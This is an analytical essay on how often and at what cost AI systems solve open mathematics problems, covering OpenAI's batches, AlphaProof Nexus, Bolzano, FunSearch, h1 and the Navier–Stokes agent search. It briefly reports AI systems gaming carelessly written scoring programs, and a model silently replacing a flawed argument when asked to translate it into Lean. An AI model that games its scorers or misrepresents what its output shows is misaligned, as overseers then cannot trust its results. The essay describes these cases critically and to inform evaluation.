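### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a hit rate

The model's chance of solving an open problem could be lower or higher than 9.3%, the result of dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems. A family isn't a solved problem, and counting only the claimed full solutions reduces the number to about 234, or 5.9%, before anyone finds more errors. But OpenAI also left out results it considered too minor, and the problems those results solved presumably remain among the 4,000.

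Calculating the hit rate per attempt from the share of problems solved also requires the number of attempts per problem. If the model had one attempt at each problem, its average hit rate would be 9.3%. If it had ten attempts at each and all problems were equally hard, a hit rate of about 1% would have produced the same share of solved problems.

The cost figure has a similar gap, because the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro covers only the attempts that produced results. If each of the 4,000 problems took as much computing as the average result, the whole batch cost between $400,000 and $4 million by Leech and colleagues' rough conversion, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per family. The cost could be higher, since a model may keep working on a problem it can't solve until it runs out of budget, as Astra did on most of Bloom's conjectures.

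It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If a model can choose a question after noticing what it can prove, its success on that question is weak evidence that it could prove a conjecture someone else chose in advance.

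The choice of problems can change the success rate several-fold. Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A model is unlikely to have become five times worse between the two, so most of the difference probably comes from which problems were on the list and what OpenAI counted as a success.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A list of these problems would be useful even without the failed attempts. A mathematician could check whether the model had tried her conjecture, and others could calculate separate success rates for old and new problems, or for number theory and geometry. They could also give the same list to the next model. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has asked AI companies to disclose the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI published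 the prompts for only ten results.

### Batches that report their failures

Some research groups do give the number of problems they tried, though their definitions of success differ widely.

#### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean, attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had formalised in the Formal Conjectures collection at the time. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine statements belong to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved.

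Problem 741, one of the other three, shows how a valid Lean proof can leave doubt about whether the intended problem was solved. Part of it is about the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. If that share never settles as one counts higher, one can use the highest level it keeps returning to (the upper density) or the lowest (the lower density). The system disproved the statement for sets whose share settles and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. Erdős's wording doesn't make clear which version he meant.

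The four unambiguous ones include problem 125, which h1 had failed to solve because Lean kept timing out. Even among systems that work entirely in Lean, one can solve a problem that another cannot.

#### QED

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe an open-source system that combines several models. They asked seven specialists to propose unsolved research projects whose solutions would be worth publishing. The specialists proposed 18, and QED solved five without any guidance during the runs. The specialists confirmed that the five results were correct, original and nontrivial, and considered three comparable to work in established specialist journals.

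Five successes in 18 projects is a rate of 28%, but with so few projects the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 53%. The rate also depends on which projects the specialists proposed, and they may well have favored ones that looked feasible. Some instead proposed longstanding problems with a reputation for difficulty, and these accounted for many of the failures.

QED's verifier is a model that checks another model's proofs without seeing how they were found. In one configuration it examined 214 candidates and accepted 17, and the specialists agreed with all 17. If the other 197 candidates were all wrong, the verifier's false positive rate was probably below about 1.5%, by the rule of three. Aletheia's verifier had passed at least 22% of the flawed responses. QED's rate is a large improvement if it holds up elsewhere, but a long search for a rare proof may need a far lower one.

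#### Bolzano

*Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger batch of attempts. In the system, also called Bolzano, several copies of a model work on a problem at the same time, and another copy criticises the results and keeps notes for the next round. Other models extracted about 3,800 open problems from mathematics and computer science papers, and Bolzano spent two or four rounds on each. It flagged 485 outputs as promising, and the researchers estimate that 214 of these are solutions, or 5.6% of all the problems.

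Most of the 214 are estimates based partly on models' judgements, although feedback from the papers' authors suggests that they are reasonable. The strictest count comes from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Bolzano flagged 41 of 420 problems from those papers, and Zámečník and colleagues report only the four solutions that they had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed. For two of them, the authors had reviewed the main idea but not the whole proof.

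One of the four answers is a polynomial of degree four in two variables, with fractions as coefficients. It is positive everywhere except at a single point, whose coordinates cannot be written exactly as fractions. An algorithm that looks for a point where the polynomial is not positive therefore cannot give a solution in fractions, even though a solution exists. This answered a question from a paper on optimisation. It is a real contribution, but much more modest than settling a conjecture open for decades.

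Nobody systematically read the about 3,300 outputs that Bolzano hadn't flagged, so the batch may contain further solutions. Zámečník and colleagues found missing assumptions, answers to weaker versions of the questions, invalid arguments and rediscoveries among the outputs. They see checking candidates as the remaining bottleneck.

#### A random sample of conjectures

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled problems instead of choosing them. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, used models to remove those no longer open, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol made the first attempt. If it gave up, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried next, given the failed attempt, and then GPT-6 Astra Pro tried, given both earlier attempts.

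| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed | Share with a proposed resolution | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |

The models proposed resolutions for 125 of the 200 conjectures. If every run had cost the median for its round, the experiment would have cost about $400, or a little over $3 per proposed resolution. The success rate fell with each round even though later rounds used stronger models, presumably because the easier conjectures had already dropped out.

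No expert in the relevant fields checked the 125. A fresh run of the same model reviewed each one and passed 84%, or about 105, but it may have shared the solver's mistakes because both were the same model. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review, a model classified about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. For some conjectures about graphs, the counterexample was five points joined in a ring, or five points with every pair joined. For another, it was a graph with a single point. Whoever posed such a conjecture had probably meant to exclude trivial cases and forgotten to say so. Some responses listed the amendments that would rescue the conjecture.

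Some of the proofs were also less original than they looked. Nine concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a later paper, though three of the nine gave an independent argument. Others followed almost immediately from known results.

The last round produced fewer resolutions, but they appear to be better. Five of Astra's six counterexamples involved a choice that the reviewing model rated as non-obvious, and seven of its 11 proofs built on earlier failed attempts. The three rounds were therefore not independent, and in those seven cases an attempt without the notes from earlier ones might have done worse.

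People had also put less work into these conjectures than into famous ones. Authors sometimes state a conjecture at the end of a paper after trying hard to prove it, and sometimes when they have just thought of it. A model that settles a newly thought-of conjecture for a few dollars has done something useful, but it hasn't solved a problem that people had tried and failed to solve for decades.

### Success rates and ambition

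The table puts these batches side by side, together with h1 and Astra's official run on Bloom's conjectures.

| Batch | Problems tried | Successes | What counts as a success | Who or what checked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof, May 2026 | not disclosed | 1 | disproof of a famous conjecture | outside mathematicians | — |
| Ten results, August 2026 | not disclosed | 10 | solution or substantial progress | Lean; specialists after publication | about $2,000 for the solutions |
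| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 families | result that OpenAI judged significant, including special cases | Lean for about 42%; specialists for some | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per average result |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 formal statements | 9 (4 problems unambiguously resolved) | proof or disproof of the formal statement | Lean; mathematicians for the meaning | — |
| h1 | 236 formal statements | 8 | proof or disproof of the intended statement | Lean; the developers for the meaning | — |
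| FrontierMath Erdős, Astra | 68 conjectures | 2 | proof or disproof of a conjecture chosen for its importance | Lean | limit of $300 per attempt |
| QED | 18 projects | 5 | complete, original and publishable proof | the specialists who proposed the projects | — |
| Bolzano, all four collections | about 3,800 | about 214 | estimated solution to a question in a paper | models; authors for many | 2 or 4 rounds per problem |
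| Bolzano, STOC 2026 papers only | 420 | 4 | confirmed solution to a question in a paper | authors of the papers | 4 rounds per problem |
| Random sample of conjectures | 200 | 125 (about 105 passed review) | proposed proof or counterexample | the same models | about $0.40 to $1.70 per attempt |

Success rates are lower for more ambitious targets, from over 60% for randomly chosen conjectures to about 3% for Bloom's list. But the standard of checking also varies, and the highest rate comes from the study in which no expert checked the answers. Of the Aletheia responses that people could grade, only 13 in 200 correctly answered the intended question. If the same share held for the 105 resolutions that passed review, about seven would be sound, or 3% of the sample. That estimate is surely too low, because the newer models are stronger and the problems are probably easier, but it shows how little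 we can conclude from the 60% until specialists have read the answers.

OEIS Open and the test on Bloom's list make a better comparison because both accept only Lean proofs, and Adamczewski worked on both. Astra's success rate on Bloom's list was 3%, compared with the 30% that models reached on the little-studied conjectures in OEIS Open, even though Astra had a larger budget. The two sets of conjectures also differ in subject, so the gap may not be due entirely to how ambitious the problems are.

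In both comparisons among its four collections, Bolzano flagged a smaller share of its outputs as promising on problems from leading conference papers than on those from more ordinary ones. With GPT-5.5 and four rounds per problem, it flagged 16% on problems from new combinatorics and algorithms papers and 10% on those from STOC 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol and two rounds, it flagged 16% on problems associated with a combinatorics workshop and 6% on those from earlier leading conferences. The screening changed somewhat between the experiments, and a flagged output may be wrong. Both differences are much smaller than the tenfold difference, perhaps because good papers also contain minor questions.

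Apparent difficulty only weakly predicts whether an attempt on a given conjecture will succeed. Before the random sample was drawn, a model had scored each conjecture for how likely someone was to solve it soon. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures that were later proved and 0.26 for those that remained unresolved, and the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. In First Proof, the time people had needed for a problem was also a poor guide to how well the systems would do on it.

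One figure from OpenAI's October release seems to contradict the general pattern. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important, or 18%, about twice the rate for all 4,000 problems on the list. One likely reason is that OpenAI published only what it considered significant. It would have published nearly every solution to a famous problem but left out many solutions to minor ones, which alone could make the model look better on famous problems than on obscure ones.

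Better models can also outweigh the added difficulty of more ambitious problems. Aletheia answered the intended question for about 2% of 700 Erdős problems, many of them obscure. Less than a year later, OpenAI's unreleased model produced what were claimed to be full solutions to about 6% of the problems on a list that Leech and colleagues describe as major open problems. Even if a third to a half of those claims fail, the newer model's success rate will be at least as high as Aletheia's, on problems that appear to be much harder.

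## Many separate attempts compared with long or coordinated ones

A mathematician with $30,000 can buy a hundred separate attempts at $300 each, one long attempt that uses the whole sum, or a hundred attempts that share results as they run. Morse's argument about cheap ideas applies only to the separate attempts. Several famous results that people credit to the number of attempts came from systems in which later work built on earlier work, so they support his argument less than they appear to.

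### Three ways to spend a budget

Let S(t) be the probability that an attempt has produced no hit after t dollars of spending. Then k separate attempts at t dollars each all fail with probability S(t)<sup>k</sup>, while one attempt with the same total budget fails with probability S(kt). The two probabilities are equal when S(t) = e<sup>−λt</sup> for some constant λ, which means the next dollar is equally likely to produce a hit however much has already been spent on the attempt.

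A long attempt is better than many short ones if its chance of success per dollar rises as it goes on, for instance because it has already proved useful lemmas or ruled out bad approaches. Some proofs are also too long for a short attempt. If writing out a proof takes $1,000 worth of tokens, a hundred separate attempts limited to $300 each can't produce it.

Separate attempts are better if the chance of success per dollar falls as an attempt continues, as it does when the attempt gets stuck. Suppose that only one of ten approaches can work, that each attempt picks one at random and never switches, and that $3,000 is enough to carry out the right one. A single $30,000 attempt has a 10% chance of success, while ten $3,000 attempts have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

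Sharing results between attempts can help far more than running separate attempts or long ones. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of finding each lemma. If thirty attempts work in isolation, the chance that any one of them finds all three is about 3%. If they pool their results, the chance of finding all three rises to 88%, because each lemma can come from a different attempt. Checking steps one at a time saves tries for the same reason. But pooling can also reduce variety. If all thirty adopt the first promising approach that one of them reports, they are hardly better than a single attempt, and a false lemma that one wrongly accepts can mislead the rest.

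Most working systems combine many separate attempts with long or coordinated work. Astra's attempts on Bloom's conjectures were separate from one another, but within each attempt the model could work for days and hand tasks to copies of itself.

### Programs that inherit from earlier programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which later attempts can build on the results of earlier ones. The language model it used is many generations old, but the paper gives unusually clear figures on repeated attempts.

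Its best-known result concerns cap sets. Take all lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. There are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, such lists, and mathematicians treat them as points in an eight-dimensional space. Three points form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set contains no such line, and the problem is to find the largest one. FunSearch doesn't ask the model for a cap set directly. It asks for a piece of a program that builds one:

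1. The researchers write a fixed program that goes through the 6,561 points in order of priority and keeps each point that doesn't complete a line with two points it has already kept. The model has to write only the function that assigns the priorities.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt in order of score.
3. The model writes a new version.
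4. The fixed program runs with the new version, and the score is the size of the resulting cap set. FunSearch throws away versions that crash or take too long and stores the others.
5. The next prompt draws on the enlarged store, and the cycle repeats.

FunSearch preserves variety by dividing its programs into separate populations, called islands, that develop independently. At intervals it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts them with good programs from the others. This is a compromise between isolating attempts and sharing programs freely among them.

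FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, where the largest known before had 496, but only four of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, about 3%, a 95% chance of reaching 512 at least once takes roughly 100 runs. A typical run sampled about a million programs, so the result depended on many samples within each run as well as many independent runs. If every run sampled a million programs, the total comes to about 35 million per success.

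AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), works on the same principle. It can rewrite whole files where FunSearch changed one short function, it uses stronger models, and it accepts scoring programs that take hours to run. The paper reports that thousands of samples are enough where FunSearch needed millions. Some of that reduction comes from richer prompts and feedback, but much of it probably comes from the better models.

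AlphaEvolve's developers also tested a version that always gave the model the original program, so no sample could build on an earlier one. This version did clearly worse than the full system on the two tasks they tried, faster matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres around a central sphere. Both tasks had a reliable score to guide the search.

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice.

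Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner then tried the system on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The search also exploited carelessly written scoring programs, for example by taking advantage of numerical tolerances. The mathematicians also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs, and found none, which could mean that the conjectures are true or that the search was too weak to refute them.

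Inheritance works on all these problems because a near miss gets a high score. A cap set of 500 points is better than one of 490, and modifying the program that built it is a sensible way to look for one of 512. An unfinished proof of a conjecture has no comparable score, because it is often unclear which of its lemmas will be useful.

### One long attempt at a formal proof

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus tries to supply the missing score by having language models rate unfinished proof sketches, and it develops new sketches from earlier ones. Its developers compared it with a much simpler agent that keeps working on a Lean file. According to Moalla and colleagues, the developers found that the simple agent could match or beat the full system at the same or lower cost, provided that it made enough separate attempts. A model's rating of a proof sketch is evidently a much poorer guide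 for the search than the size of a cap set is.

Moalla's group asked whether giving one attempt more time could also remove the need for repeated attempts. Their system, h1, gives a model a Lean file to edit. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and reports errors and remaining goals. The model can also search Lean's library and test fragments of proof. When it submits the file or uses up a fixed number of turns, an outside program checks the result. If the check fails, another model call summarises what the attempt has proved, what went wrong and which lemmas looked useful. The next round starts from the current file and that summary. The model decides how to divide the problem and when to change its approach. One accepted attempt went through 1,123 summaries, and one took 95 hours of active work.

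Of the eight open targets that h1 settled with GPT-5.6 Sol, three were conjectures about number sequences, two were about graphs, one was about whether a certain quantum state exists, and two were variants of Erdős problems. One variant concerns the smallest N for which every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to N with two colours gives some k equally spaced numbers the same colour. h1 proved that this N grows faster than 2<sup>k</sup>. These results are useful, but none is close to the most important conjectures on Bloom's list.

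The comparison between one long attempt and several shorter ones used a different set of problems, five open Erdős problems, and a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in all three systems.

| System | Attempts | Success rate | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, simple agent | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full version | 1 | 76% | $317 |

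The table follows the method of AlphaProof Nexus's developers and leaves out the cost of searches that found nothing. It also compares systems with different tools, so h1's advantage could be due to its better connection to Lean. Moalla and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within h1 and counted every failure. One long attempt reached 82.5% at an average cost of $138, while three shorter ones needed $202 to do at least as well.

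At larger budgets, though, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single attempt. This would fit a pattern in which an attempt's chance of success per dollar rises while it builds up material and falls once it has exhausted its approach. Moalla and colleagues say the right balance depends on the problem and the budget and is hard to set in advance.

The five problems are also a favourable selection, because they are the ones all three systems solved at least once. h1 failed on a sixth, Erdős problem 125, which the full version of AlphaProof Nexus had solved. MerLean, a system that breaks proofs into parts, was another exception. With Claude Opus 4.7, it solved ten of 23 graduate-level theorems, one more than h1, and repeating h1 didn't close the gap. With the next version of Claude, h1 solved thirteen, at less than half MerLean's cost per theorem. MerLean would probably have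 improved with the newer model too.

A long attempt is useful only if the model keeps working on the problem. Without instructions to persist, models sometimes treated a problem as impossible because it was open, and the summaries could reinforce this. Moalla's group therefore wrote detailed instructions, which included not giving up for that reason. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with a one-line prompt, with each attempt limited to $150. Attempts that stop early may therefore account for much of an apparently low hit rate.

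Results also depend on how much of its earlier work an attempt keeps on record. On 100 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, h1 with a cheaper model solved 50 when it summarised its work after every turn, 72 when it summarised after ten turns and 60 when it waited for 200. Frequent summaries lose useful detail, while a very long record seems to make the model perform worse. A single attempt therefore can't just keep a record of everything it has tried, and past some point it is better to start afresh.

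### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The largest coordinated search so far was on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to a moving fluid with viscosity, or internal friction. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must continue to do so or can develop a singularity (also called a blowup), in which the speed grows without bound within a finite time.

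On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that singularities can form in a fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks. Its total energy stays finite, and the outside force on the fluid stays smooth. Keeping the force smooth was the hard part, because it is easy to make a fluid infinitely fast with an infinitely strong force.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), researchers at the company heard a rumour on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Problems. They set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. Many copies of the model worked at once as agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents worked in groups and could send messages within their group.

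The first success came on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that these equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium Problems, and gave them the Euler proof. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

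The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or very roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced 300 billion tokens, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

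People made several decisions that affected the search. They had separate groups of agents work on the versions of the question that required proving smoothness and those that required a singularity. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and after a while used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. OpenAI says the guidance drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the researchers may have contributed little mathematics. But people helped decide when to separate the groups and when to share their work, a choice that FunSearch's algorithm handles through its islands.

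The two sides dispute credit. OpenAI acknowledges that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were first to find a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, but it denies having seen their work before its release. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from that work.

### Whether the Navier–Stokes proof is right

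The theorem is very probably correct, but the state of the written proof is less clear. The written proof is 166 pages long, and the Lean version has 616,000 lines. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay written soon after the announcement, Gamburd (2026) says nobody had publicly claimed to have read the written proof in full. He quotes the Clay Institute as saying the problem had "apparently been settled", and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says it "may finally have been resolved".

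In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof and the written proof differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds the solution of an equation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output (a derivative measures how fast a quantity changes). The closest statement in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. The two proofs also use different arguments to reach different bounds on the effect of pressure.

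Such differences can arise because a model that translates a proof into Lean may repair or replace the argument without indicating the change. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup> and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted this proof, but that does not support the original argument.

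Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch between the code and the written proof hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether singularities exist, but it means specialists still have to check the paper for readers who hope to learn the method from it.

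The theorem also answers a slightly different question from the one many specialists had in mind. The Clay Institute's wording allows a smooth outside force, but Scientific American notes that most experts leave it out because they assumed it made no difference. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a singularity with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Nobody outside their team had checked the claim at that point.

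### How much the number of agents explains

OpenAI has published no comparison with fewer agents or with isolated ones, so the 10,000 agents may have been essential or mostly unnecessary. Dividing $6.5 million among 10,000 isolated attempts gives each about $650. By the rule of three, if each attempt had more than about a one in 3,300 chance of producing a proof, together they would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one. The chance might have been that high for a model that had just solved the Euler problem with 100 agents, or it might have been zero, since $650 may be too little to produce a 166-page proof. The success of the coordinated search doesn't show which is true.

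Several other things changed along with the number of agents. The model was new, and OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than Astra. The model also improved during the search. The agents working on Navier–Stokes started with a proof for a closely related problem, which is a much better starting point than a bare conjecture. The rumour may also have helped by encouraging OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems that most people would have considered hopeless.

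Specialists had also brought the problem much closer to a solution than its fame suggests. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes on a lecture by Gómez-Serrano posted in June, describes major conceptual progress in recent years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the decisive idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They build a flow from an infinite sequence of layers, each smooth and needing only a smooth force. Together the layers produce a singularity, but the combined force may no longer be smooth. The remaining task was to find layers whose combined force stays smooth, and both OpenAI and the team of Alpöge and Buckmaster worked from this layering strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

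The remaining step was still hard. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, even with help from AI models. Most specialists were using a different method based on computer simulation, so they were not all stuck on the same final step. But two teams made major advances with this strategy within weeks of each other, which suggests that the problem had become tractable for current models. The success rate could be far lower on a conjecture for which nobody has a strategy, and 10,000 agents working on it might have no useful results to share with one another.

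OpenAI started with all the open Millennium Problems and had the most success with Navier–Stokes. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, including Euler. Agents working on the other Millennium Problems in September were later reassigned to Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times reports that in late October the company claimed its model had made progress on another Millennium Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI has not released that 1,147-page proof.

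A person's choice of approach can also matter a great deal, as a claim made in November suggests. Alpöge said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't fully understand. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, but according to the newspaper's other report, nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matches the actual hypothesis. If the proof holds, a mathematician's choice of approach contributed to the most famous result so far, and his account gives no reason to think that generating many independent ideas would have produced it.

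OpenAI could test fairly cheaply whether coordination helps by rerunning the Euler problem with and without messages between agents. If the agents used tokens at the same hourly rate as those on Navier–Stokes, a run of 100 agents for 50 hours would cost about $37,000. Ten runs with messages and ten without would cost about $740,000, far less than the Navier–Stokes search. The agents would have to use the original model and have no access to the published proofs. If the isolated agents succeeded about as often, the millions of messages would have added little, and the number of attempts and the quality of the model would explain most of the result.

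## Fields where ideas must be tested by experiment

Lean can check a proof without anyone reading it, but no program can determine whether a drug will kill leukaemia cells. Someone has to grow the cells, add the drug and measure the result, which can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. In fields like this, testing an idea takes up nearly all the time and money spent on an attempt, so making ideas faster and cheaper to generate does little to reduce the total.

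### The price of a test

Suppose a model writes 1,000 ideas for treating a disease for $10 in total, each idea has a 1% chance of working, and testing one costs $5,000. If nobody can tell which ideas are better, a laboratory needs about 100 tests on average to find one that works. Ranking the ideas well enough to triple the hit rate among those tested would reduce this to about 33 tests. That would save about $333,000, compared with $10 if the ideas were free.

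A ranking doesn't have to be very accurate to raise the hit rate. If its scores and the true quality of the ideas both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 is enough to triple the hit rate in the top tenth of the list. Generating many ideas then becomes useful again, because the laboratory can be more selective about which ones it tests. With 100,000 different ideas, the top 100 in the same ranking would have a hit rate of about 8.5%.

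| Ideas and ranking | Hit rate among tested ideas | Average tests for a first hit | Average cost of tests | Tests for a 95% chance | Cost of those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ideas, no ranking | 1% | 100 | $500,000 | 298 | $1,490,000 |
| Top 100 of 1,000 ideas | 3% | 33 | $167,000 | 99 | $495,000 |
| Top 100 of 100,000 ideas | 8.5% | 12 | $59,000 | 34 | $170,000 |

The additional 99,000 ideas cost $990 and save over $100,000 in tests. But the saving depends entirely on the ranking. If its scores don't correlate with quality, the laboratory needs 100 tests on average, however many ideas it starts with.

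Some experiments are quick and easy to run. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, give the example of AutoResearch, a system that tries to improve a program for training a language model. It edits a single file, and each test takes at most five minutes and is scored automatically. One computer could run nearly 300 such tests a day without anyone ranking the ideas first. Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that academic research mostly lacks these conditions, since its questions are open-ended and the importance of a result may become clear only years later.

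### How ideas fared when researchers carried them out

Experts may be poor at ranking research ideas before anyone has tried them. In the 2024 study of research ideas in natural language processing, reviewers judged a model's ideas more novel than those written by experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from that study to carry out. Experts had written 19 of these ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24.

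The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
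| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but there were so few ideas that this final difference could be due to chance.

One reason for the drop is that reviewers often assumed a proposed method would work. Once they had results, almost all of them took those into account, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs. Another reason is that six of the model's ideas originally included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

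How the model's ideas were chosen may also have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system ranked its distinct ideas in a tournament. If the ranking favored the same qualities that impress human reviewers on paper, the winners would tend to be ideas that look better than they are, and a larger pool would make the problem worse. The study didn't test this explanation.

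These results are discouraging for anyone choosing ideas on paper. Reviewers rated the model's ideas 1.2 points ahead on effectiveness before the experiments, but 0.7 points behind afterwards. An idea's scores before and after were weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement of the model's ideas. However, the study included only 24 ideas from the model, so a true correlation of 0.3 could easily look like zero. The study therefore doesn't rule out a ranking good enough to triple the hit rate, but it would be unsafe to assume that a panel of experts can provide one.

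It also gives a realistic cost for testing an idea. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so each test cost about $2,660 before computing and review. The earlier study had found about 200 distinct ideas per topic. Carrying out all of them for one topic would have cost over $500,000 and taken one person about ten years.

The ideas were all about new ways of prompting language models, and the model that generated them is now several generations old. Current models may well propose better ideas, but no comparable study has tested them by experiment.

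### Agents that run the experiments

In computer science, an agent can write the code and run the experiments, which might make tests much cheaper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from its training data.

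Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days, $3,000 for tokens and separate computing credits. The original authors then graded each resulting paper as they would a submission to a leading conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Both original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the failure.

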